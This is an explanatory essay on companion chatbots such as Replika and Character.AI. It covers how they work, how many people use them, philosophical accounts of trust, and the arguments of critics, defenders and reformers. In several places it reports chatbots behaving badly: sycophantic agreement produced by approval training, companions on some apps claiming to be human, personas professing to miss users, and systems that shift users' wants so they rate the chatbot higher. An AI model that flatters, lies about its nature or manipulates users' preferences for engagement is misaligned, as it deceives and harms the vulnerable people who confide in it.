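# AI companions, trust in machines, and the business of emotionally engaging chatbots

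## What companion chatbots are and what it means to trust one

A companion chatbot is a computer program that holds a personal conversation with its user, continuing from one day to the next. The user types or speaks, and the program answers as a friend, a partner or a fictional character would. People use these programs for company, advice, romance or sexual role-play, and often just to pass an evening. Some apps offer only this, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in much the same way, which makes it a companion chatbot too.

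Two US states also define companion chatbots by what they do. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, defines one as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many conversations. New York's law covers systems that keep information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both states exempt customer-service bots. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining companion chatbot* that neither definition depends on the marketing label.

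The company that runs a companion chatbot, its operator, sets the chatbot's instructions, can change the model behind it at any time, stores the conversations and needs to earn money from them. A person who confides in a companion is therefore also confiding in a business, and much of the public argument starts from this fact. Critics fear that long, warm conversations teach people to trust machines more than they should, which benefits the machines' owners. Defenders reply that many users are lonely, get real comfort and know they are talking to software. Both sides use the word "trust", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

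### How a companion produces a reply

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer tunes the weights on a huge amount of text until the network predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. To reply, the model takes in a text, adds a likely next piece, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. On its own, the model has no fixed name or character and keeps no record of anyone.

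The operator therefore has to supply the character as text. The app places written instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, before the user's message, and users seldom see them. These instructions define a persona: a name, a history, a tone of voice, subjects to avoid, and perhaps an order to be affectionate. On Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, users write most of the personas themselves. They had written more than eighteen million by May 2026, according to Rijo. The operator can still add its own instructions.

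Memory works in a similar way. The model retains nothing between conversations, so the app saves facts about the user and summaries of old chats in a database. When a new message arrives, the app searches the database and pastes whatever looks relevant into the text the model will continue.

Further training goes deeper because it alters the model's weights. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer and to score each reply to a message accordingly. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model produces more of whatever earns approval, whether or not it is true or good for the user. One known by-product is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. An operator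 can also replace the approval score with another measure, such as the length of a session or whether the user came back the next day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months.

All this sits inside an app with an avatar, voice, notifications and a payment screen. Court documents in a December 2024 Texas case list some of the human touches at Character.AI, including typing indicators, an occasional "um" and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These touches make it easier to mistake the answer for a person's without, as Rijo observes, improving it.

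In an invented example, Dana has talked for a year to a companion called Milo. One evening she writes, "I told my sister I'm not coming on Sunday." The app adds blinking dots for a few seconds, and then Milo's answer appears: "After what happened at Easter, I think that was the right call. I missed you today, by the way." The language model produces the fluent English and treats the message as family trouble rather than a scheduling matter. The mention of Easter comes from the database, where the app stored Dana's account of it months ago. The line about missing her comes from the persona, whose instructions call for affection and talk of feelings; the model was not processing her conversation between messages. Nothing Dana wrote shows whether staying away was wise. Milo's approval probably comes mostly from further training, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

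Suppose the operator now wants Dana to write more often. It can add a line to the instructions so that every reply ends with a question. It can retrain the model on last month's longest conversations, substitute a cheaper model, or change which memories the search brings up. Dana would notice a new avatar or a new price, but she would see these changes only as a difference in how Milo behaves, if she noticed one. Operators do announce some changes. Replika, another of the best-known companions, advertised its 2026 rebuild, including the new memory system. Some apps also let users read and correct what the database holds about them. But the company chooses what to disclose. The psychologist Jessica Szczuka, quoted in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026), says companies have "maximum control" over the data they collect and over how the algorithm behaves.

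### Three kinds of product, and how many people use them

Replika and Character.AI are apps built and sold for relationships with artificial characters. Other companies put companions inside larger products. The messaging app Snapchat has a chatbot called My AI, Meta offers AI characters on its social networks, and xAI has added animated companions to its assistant, Grok. People also sometimes talk about personal matters, such as a divorce, with general assistants they use for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

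User numbers for dedicated apps vary widely, mostly because companies tend to count everyone who ever signed up. Replika claims more than 42 million users, but De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts the figure at 2.5 million. He reports 28 million active users for Character.AI, but a better figure has since come from the company's bankruptcy case, filed in October 2026. The chief executive declared under oath that the company had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, compares this with another filing in the same case, which lists about 163 million current and past users.

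The figure of two hours a day deserves more suspicion than the 12 million because the declaration does not give the date of the measurement. Character.AI published a similar figure in March 2023, and since October 2025 it has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. The app is still running, and the company has chosen a buyer that plans to keep it going, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) estimates that English-language companion apps together have 68 million monthly users, some of them counted more than once.

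Users of companion features are harder to count, because a company can include them in the total for the larger product. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that about 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users engage with My AI. The estimate does not separate people who wanted company from those who asked one question and left.

General assistants have far more users than either group. In June 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at one billion monthly app users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). If one in eighty of them used it for company, they would match Character.AI's entire monthly audience. The true share is probably higher, at least in Britain. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the adults they surveyed there had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past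 year, most of them through general-purpose systems.

Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2025 survey that De Freitas cites, nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked children aged 8 to 17 in 2026 why they used chatbots, and 9% of those who used them gave company or someone to talk to as a reason, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The American figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, while the British one may miss children who ask a chatbot for advice about a friend but wouldn't call that company.

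### From ELIZA to Replika

People confided in chatbots long before the programs were sophisticated. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn it into a question. A user who mentioned being unhappy might get a question about being unhappy. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, which suited the program because a therapist can ask such questions without knowing anything about the world. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it because she wanted privacy.

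In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the "para-social" relationship that audiences form with broadcasters, which feels mutual although only one party knows the other. One of their cases was a radio show called *The Lonesome Gal*, in which an unseen woman murmured endearments to her male listeners and received thousands of marriage proposals. Horton and Wohl stressed that the performer controls such a relationship and that the audience can only accept it or withdraw. Control is also one-sided with companion chatbots, but they fit the description imperfectly because they answer the individual user. De Freitas argues that this reciprocity, together with constant availability and apparent empathy, draws out stronger attachment than a celebrity can.

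In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules even to desktop computers. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they entered them on that computer than on a different one, as though to spare its feelings. The participants were experienced computer users who denied they would ever behave that way. Nass and his colleagues concluded that people treat computers as social actors out of habit, without believing that computers are people.

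Interviews with current users suggest the same. Ellerton reports that Ray Djufril of the Technical University of Berlin questioned nearly thirty Replika users in writing and told the German press agency that all of them understood they were dealing with a chatbot, yet treated it like a person with its own hobbies and troubles. If people's social response to a chatbot does not depend on a false belief, then a label that reads "this is an AI" gives many users information they already have.

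Commercial companions arrived in the 2010s. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, and its current operator claims about 660 million users, an unaudited figure. Replika followed in 2017, after its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, trained a model on a dead friend's messages. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Large language models allowed a wider range of replies, because a reply no longer had to come from a fixed rule.

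### Trust, reliance and attachment

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the standard starting point is Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). In her example, Kant's neighbours relied on his habits and could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never made them any commitment. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, which makes betrayal possible. The person who trusts leaves something they care about in another's hands, allows some freedom in how to look after it, and accepts that the other could do harm.

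On Baier's account, properly trusting a chatbot requires it to have good will to depend on, which is doubtful. If a user wrongly believes or half-believes that it does, the mistake is about what kind of thing the chatbot is. But Baier does allow trust in artificial persons such as firms, and a firm runs the chatbot. She also proposes testing whether trust is morally sound by asking if it would survive each party knowing what the other was relying on. If the operator counts on Dana's loneliness to keep her subscribed, and she would leave if she learned this, their arrangement fails the test.

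C. Thi Nguyen offers a different account in "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022). He argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she stops wondering whether it will hold, even though she doesn't think it wishes her well. People can trust a search engine or an online calendar in the same way. We have to trust many things like this because nobody has time to check everything, but we may stop questioning them too soon.

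Nguyen's account is the more useful one for chatbots because we don't have to settle whether a chatbot has a mind before asking whether people trust it. Trust here means willingness to depend on a chatbot's word or discretion without checking. Reliance means acting on what the chatbot says, or turning to it for help, whatever one believes about it. Someone with no doctor within reach may follow a chatbot's medical advice while doubting all of it, and someone else may believe the advice and never act on it, so measuring one does not measure the other. Kirk and colleagues scored reliance in their trial by asking whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information, and a person who distrusted the AI could say yes to any of these.

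Trusting what a chatbot says is also different from trusting it with a secret. When Dana believes what Milo says about her sister, she depends on the model's output. When she tells Milo a secret, Milo can't control who sees it, so she depends on the operator, its staff, its security and whoever buys the company next.

Attachment to a chatbot is an emotional bond. Psychologists took the idea of attachment from the study of infants and their carers. De Freitas lists four markers: staying close to the attachment figure, feeling distress at separation, turning to the figure for comfort, and gaining from it the confidence to go out and do other things. He finds all four among users of companion chatbots, though the evidence for the last is the weakest. A user can be attached to a chatbot without trusting it.

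Whether trust is good depends on what it tracks. Engineers who study automation speak of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the trusted thing is. Suppose a chatbot's answer is right with probability p, acting on a wrong answer does harm L, and a check that would catch the error takes effort c, measured on the same scale as L. Checking is worthwhile whenever (1 − p)L is greater than c. If p is 0.95, a film recommendation isn't worth checking, but acting on an unchecked drug dose would be reckless. So no single level of trust in a chatbot is right, even for one user. Secrets are a harder case, because the user has to decide whether to share one without being able to check what the operator will do with it.

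### Three claims in one

With these terms in hand, the charge that companions train people to trust machines divides into three claims:

1. **Growth.** The longer people use a companion chatbot, the more they trust it.
2. **Spread.** Trust in the companion carries over to other AI systems, such as a bank's assistant or a medical chatbot.
3. **Excess.** Users come to trust the chatbot, or AI in general, more than it deserves.

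Trust in a chatbot can grow without becoming excessive. A new user who double-checks everything may learn over some weeks that the chatbot is dependable on certain subjects and stop checking those, which brings the user's trust closer to the chatbot's actual reliability, or makes it better calibrated. A person can also trust too much on the first evening, before trust has had time to grow, as ELIZA's early users arguably did.

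The claims also call for different evidence. A survey in which heavy users report more trust cannot establish growth, because trusting people may simply use chatbots more. Researchers need to follow the same people over time, and preferably decide at random who gets the chatbot. To test for spread, they have to ask participants about systems they have not been using. Dana might come to think well of AI in general, or she might think that Milo is special and the rest are junk. To test for excess, a questionnaire about trust is not enough. Researchers also have to measure how often the chatbot is right and find out what the operator does with the things people tell it.

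The strongest form of the worry is that companions are making whole populations too credulous about AI. This requires people to trust a chatbot too much and to extend that trust to AI in general. A weaker form requires only that someone trust one chatbot too much, which is serious enough for that person. Chatbots can also change suddenly in ways that ropes and calendars mostly can't. Dana may have spent a year learning accurately how far she can depend on Milo, but the operator can replace the model overnight, and what she learned may no longer apply.

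## The case that companions teach misplaced trust

Critics of companion chatbots rarely set out their case step by step, and no two of them make quite the same one. Assembled at its strongest, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People respond socially to social cues, even when they know that the source is a machine.
2. When people confide in a chatbot again and again and meet warmth each time, confiding becomes a habit, and they stop asking whether it is wise.
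3. The habit carries over to other AI systems.
4. The company behind the persona has interests of its own and owes the user no loyalty.
5. So people learn to trust something that its owner can turn against them.

A label would not protect anyone, because users would still respond socially to the companion. Habit turns that passing reaction into trust in Nguyen's sense, an attitude of not questioning. The company's interests are the reason for calling that trust misplaced.

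### Knowing that it is a machine

The critics agree most about the social response. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) explains it using the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", which means an automatic response that can conflict with a person's beliefs. A visitor on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon may be sure that the glass will hold and still find it hard to take a step. Similarly, Dana can know that Milo is software and still be touched when it writes that it missed her.

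Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, has studied such responses for decades. She began with Tamagotchis, plastic eggs containing digital pets that need feeding, and went on to Furbies and robot seals for the elderly. She concluded that people come to love what they look after. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she describes demonstrating a talking version of ChatGPT during a talk to her old classmates at a college reunion in 2024. She told it that the occasion was hard for her, and it answered in a sympathetic male voice that took her aback, although she had been talking to it for days. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. Afterwards her classmates asked her to help them install it. Her warning had evidently made little impression, although wanting to use a chatbot does not necessarily mean trusting it.

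Turkle's deepest complaint is that chatbots say "I". In an interview with Perfas, *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she called this "the original sin of chatbots", because there is nobody for the word to refer to. Defenders reply that people humanise objects anyway. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) gives Turkle's answer that naming a car projects personhood onto a thing, whereas a program that says "I" is a deception. But deception normally produces a false belief, and the Replika users whom Djufril questioned all knew they were dealing with a chatbot. Turkle would have to say that the word affects users' aliefs, or automatic responses, without changing their beliefs. That is an odd kind of deception, though perhaps a harder one to guard against.

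Some companions also produce plain falsehoods. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked several of them whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said yes. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so its answer probably fooled few people, but a character on Nastia that wasn't obviously playing a role said it was "fully flesh and blood". Pi, a chatbot that Mustafa Suleyman worked on before he became head of Microsoft AI, said plainly that it was an AI. These are single exchanges, so they show only that such answers occur.

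### From confiding to habit

Muldoon and Parke describe a ritual in which the companion affirms what the user shares, she feels valued and returns, and in time she may depend on the app to steady her moods. They think the pull is especially strong for people whose other relationships are unstable or full of conflict.

The design of companion apps encourages users to confide in them. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from a digital-rights group in Berlin, gives the example of a Replika user who mentioned that a friend was visiting for a few days. Six weeks later the bot asked whether the friend had got home safely. Other users said that such reminders made them feel heard, and some told the chatbot more than they had intended. The companion also never ends a conversation, so users reach no natural stopping point, as with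 an endless social media feed. According to heise online's *klicksafe brochure*, a German guide for parents also warns that companies advertise companions as a best friend to whom one can tell everything.

In *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the design of technology, describes a feedback loop. The operator uses probing questions and notifications to keep people talking, then trains its model on what they write. This makes the companion more engaging, so people write more.

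Most of this evidence is about what users tell the chatbot, and very little is about whether they believe what it tells them. That gap hardly matters for secrets, because a person who has shared one is exposed whatever she believes. It does matter for advice, since Dana could tell Milo everything and still ignore what it says about her sister.

### Where the habit goes next

The third premise fits the critics' own words least well. Muldoon and Parke write about carry-over to human partners, arguing that men who get used to an endlessly accommodating companion may come to expect the same of women. Turkle makes a similar point in Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, saying that people begin to judge human company by what a chatbot can deliver. Neither argument implies that a Replika user will be more trusting with her bank's assistant. If anything, someone who finds people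 disappointing after Milo might find the bank's assistant disappointing too.

Turkle describes how one technology prepares people for the next. In her account, toys made people ready to love a machine, and social media was "our gateway drug to conversations with machines". But if people respond socially to anything that gives off the right cues, they need not have learned to do so from toys. Weizenbaum's secretary responded this way to his chatbot without an earlier one to learn from. The more automatic the response is, the less people have to learn it from companions. Critics might do better to say that companions exploit a weakness people already have.

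Trust in a companion may carry over only to the same voice or persona. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts an older finding by Nass and his colleagues that people treated two voices from one computer as two individuals, and one voice on two computers as a single individual. If companions work the same way, Dana's trust would follow Milo to a new phone but would not extend to a strange voice on the old one. That would ease concern about misplaced trust in AI generally, but Milo would still be a serious concern, because the operator could put the same persona in charge of a shop, or replace the model behind it, and keep Dana's trust.

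*Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) comes closest to a claim about AI as a whole. It predicts that many people will believe in AI consciousness so firmly that they will campaign for AI rights. It also suggests that a chatbot with a reliable memory can lead users to trust what it says, because the memory shows that the system works. Suleyman offers both points as speculation, and the second concerns trust in a particular chatbot rather than in AI generally.

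### The company behind the persona

Koch, a German journalist, writes that companion systems have "absolutely no agenda of their own". Critics can accept this, because they think the agenda belongs to the operator. Muldoon and Parke object to the operator's one-sided control and describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". A lonely person wants to stop being lonely, but a company that sells relief by monthly subscription may lose her as a customer when she does. Their phrase "cruel companionship" adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that obstructs the good it promises.

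Muldoon and Parke qualify this more than their title suggests. Companies earn money from services that people value, so their interests partly overlap with those of users, and Muldoon and Parke say that the harmful pattern does not affect every user. They leave general assistants out of the argument because they consider the incentives behind them markedly different. The Center for Humane Technology disagrees because it thinks the makers of general chatbots have similar reasons to collect conversations. The disagreement matters because most of the British adults who turn to AI for company or support use general assistants.

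Having one's own interests is not wrong. Solicitors want their fees, and clients still trust them, partly because the law obliges solicitors to put the client first. Chatbot operators are subject to consumer law, but they do not ordinarily have a duty to put users first, though some reformers want them to.

### A friend, a therapist and a salesperson

People already trust different parties in different ways, and three questions bring out where a companion belongs among them.

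| | Who pays? | Who may repeat what is said? | Who can change the other party's character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Nobody | The friend, at some risk to the friendship | No outsider |
| Therapist | The client, an insurer or the state | The therapist, in narrow cases such as danger to life | No outsider |
| Salesperson | The seller, often by commission | The salesperson and the employer | The employer can change the script, but not the person |
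| Companion | The user, advertisers or investors | The operator, within its terms and the law, and perhaps a later owner | The operator |

Of the three tests, payment counts least against companions, because therapists charge too. A therapist also earns more from a client who comes every week for years than from one who is cured in a month. Professional codes exist partly to restrain the temptation to prolong treatment, and they expect therapists to end treatment that no longer helps. Companion operators have the same temptation to keep their customers, but they are not bound by such a code.

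On secrecy, a companion is more like a salesperson than a friend, but people tell it things few would tell a salesperson, such as their suicidal thoughts. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Character.AI* (2026). A friend can gossip too, and usually no law stops her, but she risks losing the friendship and cannot sell millions of confidences at once.

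A companion differs from all of them on the third test, because its developer can rewrite it overnight without changing its face or voice. Grief or religion may change a friend, and a sales manager may hand out a new script, but nobody can rewrite a friend that way.

People discount a salesperson's praise because they know the salesperson is trying to sell them something. A companion is also run by a company with something to sell, but it talks like a friend, so its user has no such cue. Muldoon and Parke expect operators to present product recommendations as personal advice in conversations. Figueroa would prohibit undisclosed promotion of this kind, arguing that it erases the boundary between a sale and an intimate exchange. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger objects to marketing companions as friends. According to the University of Lucerne's *Project Syndicate* (2025), he holds that a system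 without moral capability cannot be a friend.

### Simulated care and the sale of it

Suppose a charity ran Milo, charged nothing, kept every conversation on Dana's phone and never altered the model. Most of the Center for Humane Technology's complaint would no longer apply, because no company would be profiting from the conversations or training a model on them.

Turkle's argument would still hold in full. She remarks that Silicon Valley makes its money by keeping people at their screens, but her main objection is to "pretend empathy". Unlike a listener with a life of its own, Milo would have nothing at stake in the conversation, whoever funded it. About half of Muldoon and Parke's case would remain. Their worry about profit would no longer apply, but they also argue that helping others is part of what makes a relationship worth having, and that a user can never help a companion because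 it has no needs.

Suleyman wants to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he runs a business that would sell it, but he opposes companions that seem to be people. Willison (2025) quotes him asking for AI that does not claim to have feelings such as guilt or jealousy. By that standard, the charity's Milo would fail if it told Dana that it missed her, while a commercial assistant that never wrote such things would pass. A strict privacy law would address much of the Center's complaint, but not his or Turkle's.

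### Which premises carry the weight

It is an empirical question whether people respond socially to machines, form a habit of confiding in them, and carry that habit elsewhere. What operators want and what the law requires of them are also largely empirical questions. The moral claim is less obvious and lies in the step from "the owner can turn this against you" to "your trust is misplaced".

An operator's power to harm its users doesn't by itself make their trust misplaced, because people sensibly trust banks and surgeons who could do them great harm. Critics could show that operators do use the bond against their users, or probably will, which takes evidence about their revenue and their handling of data. Or they could argue that living at the mercy of someone's unaccountable choices is bad even when that person chooses well. Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers say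 this about a slave with a kind master, and Muldoon and Parke's remarks on one-sided control suggest a similar view. On its own, this argument is too broad, since it also counts against any calendar app that updates itself. Critics can reply that attachment makes a companion painful to leave, unlike a calendar.

The argument doesn't depend on the claim that trust spreads to other AI systems, provided that its conclusion covers only people who use companions. It may not even depend on the claim that people respond socially to chatbots automatically, since they might come to trust a chatbot merely because it is useful, but in that case a clear label would help more than the critics expect. The argument does require that regular use makes people more trusting and that the company has no loyalty to them. If regular use doesn't make people more trusting, companions haven't taught them to trust.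 And if the law required operators to act in their users' interests, trusting a companion with a secret might be quite sensible.

Turkle's own argument doesn't depend on either of these. It rests on the social response and on the moral claim that nobody should offer people care when no one is there to do the caring. Evidence about trust or revenue could not refute that moral claim, but people who think comfort is worth having whatever its source will not accept it.

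## The case for companions, and the case for changing how they are built and sold

Defenders of companion chatbots argue that many users have too little company or care available to them elsewhere. They say these users know they are talking to software, can judge what it is good for, and harm nobody else by using it. They conclude that the choice belongs to the users, and that anyone who wants to take it away needs a better reason than distaste.

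Sara Megan Kay started using Replika in 2021 and calls her companion, Jack, her husband. "We're lonely, not stupid," she says in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), arguing that most people who choose AI for company "know exactly what we are getting into".

### What users need and what they know

*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes two people who had not turned down human company in order to talk to a machine. Rob, an American software engineer, was caring for two sick relatives when he began talking to Lani, his AI girlfriend. He says his family and support system were failing him. If a good friend had offered to discuss his troubles over lunch, he would have gone. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works a lot, and friends in another country. She says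 that without the chatbot, she would be talking to herself or the dogs.

There are many such people. Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) reports that about 3.8 million adults in Britain were chronically lonely in 2023. It also cites health-service figures showing that more than 16,000 people had waited over 18 months for mental health treatment. But in a survey of 404 regular users that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces, the most common reasons for continuing to use companions were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots. This weakens the argument that people need companions, though enjoyment is also a legitimate reason to use them.

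The evidence only partly supports Kay's claim that users know what they are getting into. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed fifteen from each group. Many interviewees felt deep affection for the chatbot but did not credit it with real human qualities, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood". One man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, yet he described that world as make-believe. But nearly 30% of the Replika users surveyed believed that AI may already be sentient. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, says she has begun to hear something she never heard before: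 "I know it's not real, but my one is real."

A defender of companions can accept this. People are allowed to keep pets even if they hold odd beliefs about them. A well-informed choice depends more on knowing what the company does with the conversations and when it may alter the companion. Kay could understand Jack perfectly and still know very little about either.

### What users say it does for them

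A forty-year-old woman in the Manoli interviews had a visible disability and had started going out as little as possible. She and her Replika wrote a plan for leaving the house that let her text it if she needed help. Another woman said her Replika had made her more confident around people. Nearly all the Replika users interviewed would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allow. Devlin has seen something similar in her research. She told the writer Bridget Todd that companions had not meaningfully pushed lonely adults further into isolation, and that some had helped users seek deeper connections with other people, according to Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions*.

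In the same interviews, by contrast, one divorced man said he stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika, because people come with baggage, such as "a pet I'm allergic to". Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, found both effects among sixteen young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Participants reported better wellbeing and new social skills, but they also said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit and left them less interested in romance with people. Some now expected more of a future partner, which gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well, but some of their expectations were unrealistic.

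Larger numbers come from *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of 1,506 posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It reports a clear net benefit in 25.4% of cases and net harm in 3.0%. However, people who have had a bad time with a companion have less reason to join such a forum. A language model also classified the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. The figures show that satisfied users are easy to find, but not how common they are among companion users in general.

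Users are the best judges of how they feel after an evening with a companion, but they are less able to judge how the year would have gone without one, which is why researchers run trials.

### Choosing from a short list

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good, physical or moral, is not sufficient reason to override their choices. Defenders of companions can make almost the same argument. But it is fair to ask how much choice users have. A British statement, *AI therapy is no fix for Britain's mental health crisis* (2025), says that "desperation is replacing choice" and that people turn to chatbots "not because they trust them, but because they have nowhere else to go".

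This is not a reason to take companions away, since banning Lani wouldn't make Rob's friends free for lunch. But it does limit what anyone can infer from his choice. Rob preferred Lani to nothing, so she was probably better than nothing by his own standards. That doesn't show that she was as good as a companion could be, or that her terms of service were fair. The argument from need is strong against a ban, but it doesn't count against proposals to improve the product.

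Some users never chose to start a relationship with a chatbot. Of the Reddit posts, 10.2% described relationships that grew by accident out of other work with one, while 6.5% described relationships the user had sought out. Vera first used Claude for jobs like counting the calories in her dogs' food, and says that the rest "just kind of happened". Most human friendships also start that way, and people endorse them afterwards. The difficulty is that by then the relationship has already changed the person endorsing it.

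Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, stopped running it in early 2025 and still advises the company. In an interview with Rödder (2026), in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, she defends companions by likening them to a knife, which can be used to kill someone or make a salad. She also compares them to dogs and cats, which people have deep relationships with but don't mistake for humans. She says loneliness was epidemic before the apps arrived and that they could help end it. She accepts that responsibility lies with the founders of such apps, but she wants the industry to set its own standards because regulation "can ban things" and she doubts it can do much else.

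Her comparisons to knives and dogs leave out the operator, which can learn how people use a companion and change how it behaves. Respect for users' choices doesn't lead to her view of the law either. California's companion law, for instance, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and keep a protocol for preventing suicide, but neither requirement stops an adult from using a companion. Someone who thinks users should decide for themselves has a reason to support disclosure rules, because users need to know what they are choosing.

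### Novels, radio and chatbots

Defenders also appeal to history. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people feared that novels would waste young minds. In the early twentieth, they accused radio of crowding out reading, and now they complain that the young don't read enough. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* traces this sequence and argues that people with experience of a new technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young.

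The sociologist Stanley Cohen called this pattern a "moral panic", a term that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies to new media. It means a period of intense public fear about a supposed threat to society's values. News coverage often amplifies the fear, and calls for stricter control follow. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* describes the response to a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide as the start of one. The Philosophical Salon borrows Kirsten Drotner's related argument that a "media panic" shifts attention from underlying social problems to one technology. On this reading, a troubled adolescent's bond with a chatbot is a symptom of pre-existing vulnerabilities.

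This argument has some force, because adults have often been wrong about new media, which makes their present alarm weak evidence that companions do harm. But the list of past panics is a biased sample. It includes only fears that now look silly and leaves out those that proved right, such as the early worries about cigarettes. Devlin herself says that panic over a new technology is sometimes "entirely justified", and Kuyda's own comparison is with the smartphone, which she thinks is probably bad for us in many ways as well as good. The point about symptoms is also weaker than it seems, since a person's troubles can come before the chatbot and still get worse because of it.

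Devlin likens loving a companion to loving a fictional character, except that the companion talks back. Companions also differ from novels in that their operators can learn from users' reactions. A reader who cries over *Anna Karenina* gets the same ending as everyone else, and the publisher never hears about it, but when Dana cries over something Milo wrote, the operator can keep a record and use it to train the next version.

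In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben argues that researchers start over with each new alarm because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so useful policy comes late. Past panics are therefore no reason to wait and see. Comparing companions with earlier technologies works best as a reply to the sweeping charge that companions are ruining a generation. It hardly bears on who should keep users' conversations, a question that did not arise with novels.

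### Judging a chatbot by what it does to its user's wants

A third group accepts much of the defence but still wants large changes. Todd, who spent a year reporting on adults with AI companions, thinks the risk of serious harm to most healthy adults is fairly low. She says her biggest mistake was focusing on the users, when the problem was the companies that build simulated intimacy for power and profit. Knox (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, likewise looks for the harm in particular traits that a designer could remove, such as a relationship with no natural end or a companion that acts needy. Even the Center for Humane Technology, the source of much of the critics' case, has given airtime to two MIT researchers, Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, who want to build companions that help people thrive. These reformers object to what developers train the system to do and what operators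 get paid for, rather than to companionship itself.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) supply the theory in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. "Alignment" is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Usually, people specify or demonstrate their goals, then judge how well the system meets them and correct it. This assumes that the goals exist beforehand and don't change. That assumption may fail in a long relationship, because the chatbot affects both what the user wants and how she rates the chatbot. Socioaffective alignment means aligning the system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

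Let w be the user's wants, a the chatbot's conduct, and u(a, w) how well that conduct satisfies those wants. If w is fixed, the developer only has to find the conduct that maximizes u. But if today's conduct also helps determine tomorrow's wants, so that w(t+1) = f(w(t), a(t)), the system can raise u either by serving the wants the user already has or by changing them into wants that are easier to serve.

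Suppose that in January Dana values an evening with her sister at 8 and an evening with Milo at 5. Milo sympathises with her about her sister for months, and by December she values them at 4 and 7. If she then spends an evening with Milo instead of her sister, she gains 3 by her December values but loses 3 by her January values. A satisfaction survey from the operator in December would record the gain.

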